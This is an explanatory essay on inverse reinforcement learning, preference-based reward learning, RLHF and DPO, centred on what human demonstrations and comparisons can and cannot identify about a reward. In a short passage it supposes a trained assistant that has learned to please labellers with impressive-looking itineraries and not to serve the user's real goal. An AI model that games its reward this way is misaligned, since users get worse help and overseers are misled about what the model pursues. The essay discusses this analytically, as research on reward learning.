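# What inverse reinforcement learning and preference-based robot learning still teach about AI that follows instructions

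## Learning goals from people before language models

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. In preference-based reward learning, a closely related method, a machine infers a person's goal from their choices between two or more options. Researchers in machine learning and robotics developed both between the late 1990s and the late 2010s because a machine that plans its own actions needs a numerical goal, and people who know what they want are usually bad at expressing it in numbers. The same difficulty affects today's AI assistants, which take instructions in plain language and whose developers train them partly with a method derived from these earlier ones.

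### A mug and a trip

A robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee across a table to its user, and a laptop lies in the way. The user asked only for the coffee, but would be a little annoyed if the mug took a needlessly long route, and far more annoyed if it passed over the laptop or arrived half empty. Roboticists often use versions of this scene. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a person pushes the arm off its path to keep the coffee away from their laptop. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), people teach an arm to avoid a laptop and, as a separate task, to keep a cup upright. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the arm carries a fragile ceramic cup that may slip. A person stands beside the table, and the objects nearby include a laptop, an apple and a fork.

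One complete path of the arm, from pick-up to delivery, is a trajectory. A policy is the rule that fixes what the arm does in each situation. A reward function gives a number to each step or outcome, and it serves as the formal statement of what the user wants: the better a path is by the user's lights, the higher its total. Robotics researchers often build the reward out of features, which are measurable quantities such as the length of the path, the tilt of the cup or its distance from the laptop. Each feature f gets a weight w, and the reward is the weighted sum:

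R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Learning what the user wants then comes down to learning the weights.

Suppose the only features that count are the path's length in metres and the seconds the mug spends above the laptop. The penalty per metre is fixed at 1, and the penalty per second, w, is unknown. The direct path is 1 metre long and keeps the mug above the laptop for 2 seconds, so it scores −1 − 2w. A detour of 1.4 metres avoids the laptop and scores −1.4, so it is better whenever w is above 0.2.

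The user can reveal this through a demonstration, by guiding the arm round the laptop by hand, or through a pairwise comparison, by watching both paths and picking the detour. If these are the only two paths available and the user makes no mistake, the machine learns from either method only that w exceeds 0.2, not whether it is 0.3 or 300. If the laptop was in a bag during the demonstration, the machine learns nothing about w.

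*Physical Interaction as Communication* tests whether a robot arm does better by learning a reward function than by simply copying the path a person pushes it along. One version of the robot only bends its current trajectory in the direction of each push and learns nothing about the task. Another version treats each push as evidence about the reward. After four corrections, this second version avoids the laptop and follows the person's preferred path without further help.

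As a text-based counterpart to the mug example, suppose a user asks an assistant to plan a long weekend in Lisbon for under 900 euros. The user hates night flights, is travelling with a parent who cannot manage stairs, and assumes that nobody would pay for a non-refundable room without asking first, but leaves all of this out of the message. The same terms apply here. The trajectory is the full sequence of searches, drafts and bookings, and the policy is the rule that produces the assistant's next move. An itinerary that the user put together last year would count as a demonstration, and a choice between two draft itineraries is a comparison.

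*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes a system that books flights for a user called Alice, whose feelings about red-eye flights are unknown. The system has her choose between candidate reward functions that would book different flights. She chooses the one that would book an expensive daytime flight, and the system infers that the penalty for a red-eye should outweigh the penalty for price.

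### From watching people to questioning them

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) credits him with two reasons to study it. IRL might yield models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. A reward function also transfers better than a policy, because a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless while the reward still applies. For example, if a robot has learned a path that avoids a laptop and someone moves the laptop to the other side of the table, the path is wrong but the reason for avoiding laptops still holds.

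Ng and Russell (2000) formalised the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the observed agent behaves optimally and characterised all the reward functions that would make its behaviour optimal. This set is large and includes the function that gives zero reward to everything, which makes every behaviour equally good. Some of this ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data. Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among the rewards that fit, preferring one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This makes the problem solvable but does not guarantee that the chosen reward is the agent's own.

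Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert without knowing the expert's true reward weights. They assumed that the expert tries, not necessarily successfully, to maximise a weighted sum of known features. A policy's μ is the list of how much of each feature it collects on average, with later steps counting for less. The policy's value is w · μ, where w is the list of weights. If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, any policy whose μ is within a distance ε of the expert's has a value within ε of the expert's, whatever the true weights are.

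Their algorithm reduces the distance in rounds, starting from a random policy. Each round finds the weights on which the expert outperforms every policy so far by the widest margin, then computes the optimal policy for those weights. The rounds stop when the margin falls below ε, and a mixture of the policies found along the way performs about as well as the expert. Abbeel and Ng state that the algorithm need not recover the expert's reward. That is fine for the mug as long as the table stays the same, but on a different table the arm would need the true weights, which the algorithm may not have found.

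The guarantee also depends on the list of features. If the true reward has a component that the list cannot express, Abbeel and Ng show that the shortfall grows in proportion to that component's largest value, so it can be large if the list omits something important, such as the laptop. In a footnote to their 2004 paper, they write that a reward function may be easy to state in English, such as a driver's "personal happiness", but still very hard to express as a function of the states that a learning algorithm works with.

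Real demonstrators are also inconsistent. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allowed for this with a probabilistic model in which routes of equal reward are equally likely and better routes are exponentially more likely. They fitted it to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks, and described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance the driver covered. Always predicting the fastest route matched 72.4%. The improvement is statistically solid but modest, and one could fairly conclude that much of what taxi drivers want is to get there quickly. Ziebart and colleagues learned a single set of weights for all 25 drivers, so any preference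 particular to one driver was averaged with those of the others.

All of this needs demonstrations, and few people can steer a robot arm with seven joints through a graceful path. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, asked people to compare two trajectories instead. Their system maintains a probability distribution over possible weights. It constructs the pair of trajectories whose comparison should eliminate as much of that distribution as possible, asks the person to choose between them, and updates the distribution based on the answer. With the mug, the choice between the direct path and the 1.4-metre detour divides the possible weights at w = 0.2. Repeating that question would be wasteful, but asking about a 3-metre detour would divide them at w = 1. In a simulated driving task, this method approached the right reward faster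 than versions that did not select their questions or did not construct new trajectories for them.

Even so, learning a reward from comparisons is slow. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) point out that each answer is binary, while the unknown reward is continuous and has many dimensions. They therefore combined comparisons with demonstrations.

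Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) also used comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, but they replaced hand-built features with a neural network that learned the reward from raw observations. Their system runs three processes at once. An agent acts and trains on a predicted reward. A person compares pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the agent. A reward model, the network that scores behaviour in the person's place, trains to predict the person's choices.

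Contractors took three to five seconds on an average comparison. With 700 of these comparisons, the agent performed nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses the true reward. It did less well on Atari games, and with human feedback it never got past the first level of Qbert. The most telling result was that a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour to give.

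Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to language models in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues used it to train a summariser in 2020, and Ouyang and colleagues used it in 2022 to build InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions. The approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three basic steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, fit a reward model to human preference data, and optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Developers now combine RLHF with other techniques, including reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

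*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a language model with the same formal framework as the robot arm. The situation is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the action's only effect is to add that token to the text. This description lacks a reward, so developers have to produce one from data about people.

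### What survived the move to language models

| Work | What people supply | What the method keeps about the reward | Who picks the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell | Optimal behaviour | One reward, chosen by rule of thumb | No questions |
| Abbeel and Ng | Demonstrations | Weights that need not be the true ones | No questions |
| Ziebart and colleagues | Records of everyday driving | One set of weights | No questions |
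| Sadigh and colleagues | Comparisons of trajectories | A probability distribution over weights | The system, to eliminate the most possibilities |
| Christiano and colleagues | Comparisons of short clips | The average of a few networks | The system, by the networks' disagreement |
| Basic RLHF recipe in Lambert | Preferences between answers | One reward model | No selection step in the recipe |

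The table partly reflects a shift from careful roboticists who tracked their uncertainty to language-model developers who discarded it, but not all IRL methods had an explicit distribution over rewards. Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 Bayesian version has one, while the probabilities in Ziebart and colleagues' model are over routes, given a single best set of weights. Christiano and colleagues took an intermediate approach. They trained a small ensemble of reward models, three by default, each on a random resample of the comparisons, and used the spread of the predictions as a rough measure of uncertainty. They then trained the agent on the average prediction.

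A single estimate of w leaves out how uncertain the robot is. In the mug example, a robot with the single estimate w = 0.15 carries the coffee straight over the laptop. A robot whose distribution for w runs from 0.1 to 10 has reason to slow down or ask, because the right path depends on where in that range the true value lies.

Active choice of questions has a more mixed record. Christiano and colleagues sampled about ten times as many pairs of clips as they would show, then asked the person about the pairs on which their ensemble of three networks disagreed most. In some tasks, this did worse than picking pairs at random. They called their method a crude approximation and left the ideal, choosing questions by the expected value of the answer, to future work. The result is therefore evidence only against this approximation. Networks can disagree about a pair of clips for reasons that have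 little to do with how useful the person's answer would be, and three is a small number of networks for measuring disagreement.

Cost probably mattered as much as the experiment. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in labour for 5,000 comparisons, at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already so close, they saw diminishing returns in further reducing the number of human answers. That reasoning holds for contractors who compare clips for hours, but not for someone planning a weekend in Lisbon, who will tolerate perhaps two or three questions.

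The same experiments showed that the timing of comparisons can matter a great deal. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. As the agent improved, it reached situations that the early comparisons had not covered.

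Preference-based learning still uses an explicit model of the person, though it is harder to spot. Christiano and colleagues assumed that the chance of a person preferring one clip depends on the difference between the two clips' total rewards, as in the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. They added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that human raters make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is. Lambert's account of reward modelling for language models also begins with Bradley-Terry. In IRL papers, the assumption about the person appears near the start, where readers can dispute it, but in a language model's training code it is the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, which makes it easy to forget that it is a claim about how people choose.

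Dropping hand-built features mostly helped. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, one of the older methods compared needs ten extra demonstrations for each feature missing from the robot's list. Nobody could list every feature that matters in planning a weekend in Lisbon, let alone in everything people ask of an assistant. But with hand-built features, an engineer could look up the weight on the laptop feature and see that it was too low, which isn't possible with a neural reward model.

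### Where a goal has to be inferred today

The robot arm inferred a person's goals at one point, when the person taught it and it updated. With language models, goals must be inferred in three places, and the evidence is different in each.

During training, developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers. These people mostly don't know the eventual user, and they judge answers to other people's requests. They may well teach the model that travellers generally dislike night flights, but they cannot teach it about this user's parent and the stairs.

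When someone uses the assistant, it works from their message, the earlier conversation, and what it learned in training. No one fits a new reward function. The assistant has to decide from a sentence or two what "under 900 euros" covers and whether permission to plan includes permission to book. This is the closest counterpart to the mug, because the instruction is short and leaves most of what matters unstated. A better reward model helps only to the extent that this user resembles the people whose comparisons trained it.

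In the remaining case, the roles are reversed. The trained model is the demonstrator, and a developer tries to infer what it pursues from its behaviour. If the assistant keeps recommending expensive hotels, it may have learned to value comfort, or it may have learned that labellers approve of impressive-looking itineraries. On most requests, the two would produce the same answer. This is close to IRL as Russell first described it, with the trained model in place of the animal. Ng and Russell likewise listed finding the reward that a natural system is optimising as one use of IRL.

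## Identifiability: what unlimited data cannot settle

With enough test requests, a developer could probably distinguish an assistant that values comfort from one that aims to impress labellers. But some pairs of goals would produce identical evidence of a given kind, so a learner could not distinguish them even with unlimited evidence of that kind. Researchers then call the reward function partially identifiable.

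*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out what several popular kinds of evidence leave undetermined about a person's reward function. It assumes an idealised learner with unlimited data and a correct model of how the person behaves, so a real learner will probably be able to determine less.

### Ambiguity and tolerance

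Skalse and colleagues treat a source of data as a function f that maps a reward function to all the data a person with that reward would produce. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of this data can distinguish the two rewards. The source's ambiguity is the resulting division of all reward functions into groups that produce the same data. The learner can find the right group but has no grounds for choosing within it.

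The intended use of a reward also sorts reward functions into groups. Let g be the function that takes a reward and returns what somebody wants from it, such as the best policy for a particular table. Rewards with the same g are interchangeable for that purpose, and this second grouping is the ambiguity tolerance of the use. The source is good enough for the use if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

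In the coffee example, the choice of the 1.4-metre detour showed only that the laptop penalty w exceeds 0.2. That is enough if the arm will only ever choose between that detour and the direct path. On a table where the only way round is 3 metres long, the same evidence doesn't determine which path the arm should take.

Some ambiguity comes only from how rewards are shifted and scaled. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states produce the same behaviour in every possible environment as rewards of (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). The second list is the first with 1 subtracted and the result divided by 3. They call this representational unidentifiability and regard it as superficial. They classify Ng and Russell's all-zero reward the same way. They are mainly concerned with experimental unidentifiability,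 where several rewards explain the behaviour in one environment equally well but would lead to different behaviour in another.

### Potential shaping

One large family of changes to a reward leaves behaviour untouched while making the reward look completely different. Let s be the state before a step, a the action and s′ the state after it. The discount γ is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Potential shaping assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is zero once the task has ended, and changes the reward to

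R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, a task might have two steps, from A to B and from B to the end, with a discount of 0.9. The potentials of A, B and the end are 0, 5 and 0.

| | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| B to the end | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −4 |
| Return from A | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | | 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 |

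The return, or discounted total reward, is 0.9 with or without shaping. The agent gains B's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving one step later, and discounting makes the two amounts cancel exactly. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and it shifts the return of every route from that state by the same amount. If B had a second exit with a reward of 0.4, shaping would turn the exits' rewards of 1 and 0.4 into −4 and −4.6, so the first exit would still be better by 0.6.

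A reader who took the shaped rewards as a description of what the person wants would conclude that the person loves being at B and hates finishing. The same reader would conclude the opposite from the original rewards, even though both sets of rewards produce identical behaviour.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied shaping as a way to speed up learning by rewarding an agent for progress. They proved that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, and that no other added reward guarantees this without further knowledge of the environment. Other bonuses can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an agent learning to ride a bicycle that rode in circles because its reward was badly shaped. An engineer can therefore add potential shaping to a reward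 freely, but for the same reason, someone inferring a reward from behaviour cannot detect that shaping.

### What behaviour and comparisons determine

A person who always acts optimally reveals which actions are best in each state, but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a person's policy determines the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal. Their result assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action some of the time. This assumption helps the learner, because without it the all-zero reward would fit every policy. A learner that sees only trajectories learns even less, because an optimal agent may never visit some states. If a good driver never skids, the learner can infer only that the reward for skidding isn't high enough to make skidding on purpose worthwhile.

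Imperfect behaviour is more informative than optimal behaviour. A Boltzmann-rational person takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's advantage, the difference between its long-run value and that of the best action, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Slightly worse actions turn up often and much worse ones rarely, so the learner can infer from the frequencies how much worse each action is. Two kinds of ambiguity remain. One is potential shaping. The other arises when an action can lead to several states, because moving reward from one outcome to another doesn't change behaviour as long as the average stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution.

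*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that neither kind of ambiguity matters if the environment stays the same, because all the remaining rewards rank every policy in the same order. Optimal behaviour reveals only which policies rank highest, except in tiny environments such as one with a single state and two actions. The rest of the ranking matters in practice because, as Skalse and colleagues note, reinforcement learning often fails to find the best policy, and a developer whose agent learns the tenth-best policy would like the reward to distinguish it from a terrible one.

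Comparisons follow the same pattern, with the odd result that a person who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of choosing the better of two trajectories is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)),

where the gap is the difference between their returns. With β = 1, a gap of 1 gives a choice rate of 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. A learner that sees enough repeated answers can invert the formula and recover both gaps. If the person never erred, both rates would be 100%, and the learner would know only which trajectory was better in each pair.

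Skalse and colleagues show that if a person can compare any fragments of behaviour, including a single step against no step, the person's error rates determine the reward of every step that can occur, which rules out even potential shaping. If the person compares only complete trajectories from the start of the task, which is closer to how labellers judge written answers, the comparisons can't rule out some potential shaping.

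Error-free comparisons can be inadequate even for finding a good policy. Suppose a user prefers a full mug to a half-full one, and a half-full mug to a full one with a soaked laptop. One path always delivers the mug half full. Another always delivers it full but soaks the laptop one time in ten. The user's ranking would be the same whether they would accept that risk or be appalled by it. To settle which path is better, the user would have to compare the gambles, not just the results.

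The table sets out the results of Skalse and colleagues, and of Skalse and Abate, for a single environment.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What it leaves open | Enough for an optimal policy? | Enough to rank all policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes | No, except in special cases |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Potential shaping, S′-redistribution | Yes | Yes |
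| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only steps that cannot occur | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Some potential shaping, steps the agent can never reach | Yes | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least the unit of measurement, in some environments much more | Not always | Not always |

The results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress. If a person errs on one comparison in ten however far apart the options are, they choose the better option 90% of the time whatever the gap, so their answers don't reveal its size. The 10% chance of a random answer that Christiano and colleagues allowed for does less damage. With it, gaps of 1 and 3 produce choice rates of about 71% and 91%. A learner that ignored the random answers would infer gaps of about 0.9 and 2.3, making the second look 2.6 times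 as large as the first instead of three times.

Even if the noise has the right form, comparisons can recover only the product of β and the gap when β is unknown, so the unit of measurement is lost. Large gaps are hard to measure even when β is known. With β = 1, a gap of 8 leads to about one wrong choice in 3,000, and few people will answer the same question that many times. It seems fair to trust comparisons for the order of options and to treat the distances between them as partly dependent on the model of the person.

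### Using a reward in a new environment

S′-redistribution is harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal chance, and the person's reward is 1 in both. An alternative reward gives 10 for the first state and −8 for the second. Both rewards average 1, so the person would behave identically under either, and a learner watching the person cannot tell which reward they have.

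Now the odds change to 90 to 10. The true reward still averages 1, but the rival averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−8) = 8.2. If another action brought a guaranteed reward of 2, the person would switch to it, but a machine that had learned the rival would not.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the odds of an action's outcomes differ between the old environment and the new one, then for any number, some reward fits the original data perfectly and gives that action exactly that average in the new environment. This holds even when the change in the odds is tiny. For example, a rival reward of (1 + x, 1 − x) averages 1 at even odds and 1 + 0.02x at odds of 51 to 49, so with x = 500 the average rises from 1 to 11.

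Skalse and Abate use a scale from 0 to 1 to measure how differently two rewards rank policies. If the probabilities of where actions lead change at all, even in a single state, some rewards that fit the original data will differ by the maximum of 1. They illustrate this with an agent on a slippery grid, where a step to the right may also drift up or down. Two rewards both average 1 for moving right on this grid, but on a floor with good grip, the agent goes right under one and left under the other.

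Changing the discount has a similar effect, this time because of potential shaping. In the two-step task above, suppose the agent at A can also go straight to the end for a reward of 1. At a discount of 0.9, the route through B is worth 0.9 under both the original and the shaped reward, so the direct route is better under both. At 0.8, the route through B is worth 0.8 under the original reward but 4.5 + 0.8 × (−4) = 1.3 under the shaped one, which makes it better than the direct route. Someone who infers a reward from an impatient person and gives it to a patient machine may have this problem.

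There are two reasons to read these theorems more narrowly. The first is that the result about odds holds only when rewards depend on where an action leads. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, a single number replaces the example's 10 and −8, so there is nothing to redistribute. Skalse and Abate accept this exception only if the person's real reward has that form. Often it won't, at least not in terms the learner can observe. A user whose mug may slip from the gripper cares whether it slipped, not only which movement the arm chose.

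The second reason is that the theorems describe the worst case. They show that the data do not rule out (10, −8), not that a learner would select it. Most learners are biased towards simple rewards, and (1, 1) is simpler. Skalse and Abate grant that if the true reward is probably simple and the learner is biased towards simple rewards, the result may well be close to the truth. Whether a learned reward carries over to a new environment then depends on the learner's biases, which are hard even to describe for a neural reward model.

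### Evidence from several environments

The most direct remedy is to watch the person in more than one environment. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may want only x, or it may also like a square y on the way. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, y has value of its own, and the distances indicate roughly how much.

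Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can design environments freely needs few of them. Their method starts with a knockout tournament that pairs up the states and lets the agent choose, within each pair, whether to stay where it is or move to the other. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a second tournament finds the worst. At every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which shows where the state lies on a scale from worst to best. A single environment can test all the states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. For 100 states and a precision of one hundredth, the method needs about 21 environments, with seven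 for each tournament and seven for the gambles.

Nobody can rearrange the world this freely, so Amin and Singh also tested a case where the experimenter can only build walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They tried 100 random mazes one at a time, with a range of settings for a standard IRL method. Even the best combination of maze and settings misjudged some square by more than 5, half the value of the best square. Their alternative method chooses each new maze by how much it is expected to shrink the set of rewards that still fit the observed behavior. They prove that this method needs more mazes than the best possible plan by at most a logarithmic factor.

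*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that observing two agents with the same reward can be enough to determine that reward up to an added constant. The agents, like Boltzmann-rational ones, must choose better actions more often without always choosing the best. They must also differ in the right way, either in the probabilities of what their actions lead to or in how much they discount future rewards.

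The two-step task shows why this works. At a discount of 0.9, the original and shaped rewards predict the same choices at A. At 0.8, they predict different choices between the route through B and the direct one, so the choices of a second, less patient agent would distinguish the shaped reward from the original. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that the reward remains ambiguous if some non-trivial shaping for the first environment changes it in exactly the same way as some shaping for the second.

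This is consistent with the transfer theorem because the two results make different assumptions. Skalse and Abate point out that Cao and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state and the action, which excludes S′-redistribution. If the reward also depends on the outcome, two environments may be too few. For an action with two possible outcomes, the average rewards at odds of 50 to 50 and 90 to 10 give the learner two equations for two unknowns, which is enough to exclude (10, −8). With three possible outcomes, the learner would need a third set of odds.

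Even a person who tries to help a machine learn a reward cannot make up for a lack of varied situations. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) discuss a proposal by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which a person works alongside the machine and actively tries to clear up its uncertainty. They observe that the reward remains unidentifiable when there is only one task.

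This remedy is more practical for a developer who wants to know what a trained model pursues than for an assistant trying to infer what a user wants. The developer can write thousands of test situations, and so comes fairly close to Amin and Singh's unrestricted experimenter. An assistant planning someone's weekend in Lisbon has only that one trip to learn from.

Another remedy is to combine different kinds of data. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together narrow down the reward more than either alone if each can distinguish some rewards that the other cannot. For instance, the exact return of each complete trajectory reveals the (10, −8) reward as soon as a trajectory passes through one of the two states, but it leaves some potential shaping undetected. The long-run average value of each action detects that shaping but misses the (10, −8) reward. Within a single environment,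 however, most of the usual sources leave similar ambiguities. At least if the noise is exactly as assumed, noisy comparisons of fragments already determine everything that demonstrations could, so demonstrations would add nothing to unlimited comparisons. When Palan and colleagues added demonstrations to comparisons, the benefit was that the robot learned faster.

### Acting well when several rewards fit

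One reply is that the machine rarely needs the person's true reward, because a good policy is enough. Abbeel and Ng built their method on this idea, and Skalse and colleagues largely support it. They find that within one environment, almost every data source they study is sufficient for an optimal policy, with the exception of error-free comparisons. The reply is much weaker when the machine has to act in situations its training data did not cover, as with the mug on a different table.

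Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the approach of Skalse and colleagues only classifies data as sufficient or insufficient. The data count as insufficient if two rewards that fit them lead to different results, even if the difference is trivial. Lazzati and Metelli propose to measure the difference. They treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the reward, and call the rewards that satisfy every constraint the feasible set. They then define a loss L(r, x), which measures how bad it is to choose x if the true reward is r, and recommend the x whose largest loss over the feasible set is smallest.

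In the mug example, suppose the evidence leaves w anywhere between 0.1 and 10. If the arm goes straight over the laptop and w is 10, it scores −21 instead of the detour's −1.4, a loss of 19.6. If it takes the detour and w is 0.1, it scores −1.4 instead of the direct path's −1.2, a loss of 0.2. By this method, the arm should take the detour, and it can do so without learning more about w.

Lazzati and Metelli contrast this with the usual practice of picking an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treating it as the true reward. They also note that some older imitation methods, including Abbeel and Ng's, in effect follow the cautious rule.

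In one experiment, a simulated person called Alice assigns values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to three kinds of object on a three-lane road. The algorithm has to estimate how much she prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. The true figure is 0.39. The algorithm receives six pieces of feedback, made up of demonstrations, comparisons of trajectories and comparisons of policies. The rewards consistent with all six put Alice's preference anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm returns the midpoint, 0.2, which cannot be wrong by more than 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

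The guarantee holds, but the range includes zero, so six pieces of feedback are not enough to determine which of the two policies Alice prefers. Lazzati and Metelli call the remaining worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback. When it is too high, they recommend collecting more feedback or, if no more is available, accepting a weaker guarantee.

The method also depends on limits chosen in advance. Lazzati and Metelli confine every reward to values between 0 and 1 and let it depend on the state, the action and the time step, but not on the outcome, so a rival like (10, −8) cannot arise. Without some limit, the worst case could be arbitrarily bad and the rule would give little guidance. The rule also uses no probabilities, so a far-fetched reward has as much influence as a likely one. In the mug example, raising the upper limit on w from 10 to 1,000 would not change the decision,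 since the rule already chooses the detour. But if the detour were 15 metres long, the arm would go straight over the laptop with a limit of 10 and take the detour with a limit of 1,000, even though we had learned nothing new about the user.

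## What comparisons of written answers can identify

Labellers who supply data for a reward model usually compare two complete answers to the same prompt, which correspond to two complete trajectories from the same starting state. Such comparisons cannot detect potential shaping, which for text means that they do not show how good the answers to one prompt are relative to the answers to another.

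### Scores on different prompts

Let r(x, y) be the score of answer y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry chance that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between their scores, and an amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt cancels from the gap:

(r(x, y₁) + f(x)) − (r(x, y₂) + f(x)) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

With β = 1, a reward model that scores two Lisbon itineraries 2 and 1 predicts that labellers will choose the first 73% of the time. It makes the same prediction for two answers to a tax question scored 7 and 6. Swapping the two pairs of scores would change neither prediction, so comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't distinguish the two scorings. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt x.

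This does no harm in the use for which developers build reward models. They train the language model to score well, minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which is usually the same model before this stage of training. The penalty is a constant λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The best policy under this objective is

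π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all answers to x add up to 1. A shift of f(x) multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so the policy stays the same. Suppose the reference model gives the first itinerary a probability of 20% and the second 80%, and λ is 1. Scores of 2 and 1 raise the first to 40%, and so do scores of 7 and 6.

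Putting scores from different prompts on one scale causes problems. A filter that keeps only answers scoring above 5 would keep both tax answers and discard both itineraries, although nothing in the labellers' comparisons supports that choice. Picking the best of several answers to one prompt is safe. Comparing two assistants by their average scores is safe only if both answered the same prompts, because then the shifts cancel. An assistant that used the score of its best draft to decide whether to send it or ask the user a question first would be relying on the score's absolute level, which the comparisons don't determine.

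Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier work normalised scores to average zero on every prompt. This removes the ambiguity by convention. A positive score then means that an answer is better than average for its prompt, so the least bad answer gets a positive score even if every answer is bad. A developer who needs a common scale across prompts has to collect other data, such as ratings of single answers against a fixed standard.

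The same problem can arise within one prompt. If labellers compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, adding 5 to the scores of A and B changes no prediction about the comparisons they made. The data can determine all the gaps between scores only if chains of comparisons link every answer to every other. Preferences across the pairs also have to go both ways, because if everyone prefers A and B to C and D, the data put no upper limit on the gap between the pairs. A neural reward model uses the same network to score every answer, so it still scores an answer that no chain reaches, but that score depends on how the network generalises.

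### A training method built on the equivalence

Rafailov and colleagues used this ambiguity to simplify training. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), merges RLHF's reward modelling and reinforcement learning into one step. It starts by solving the formula for the best policy for the reward:

r(x, y) = λ log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + λ log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. The Bradley-Terry formula then contains only probabilities that can be computed from the two language models. A developer can train the language model directly to fit the labellers' choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as the existing methods for controlling sentiment, summarising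 and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

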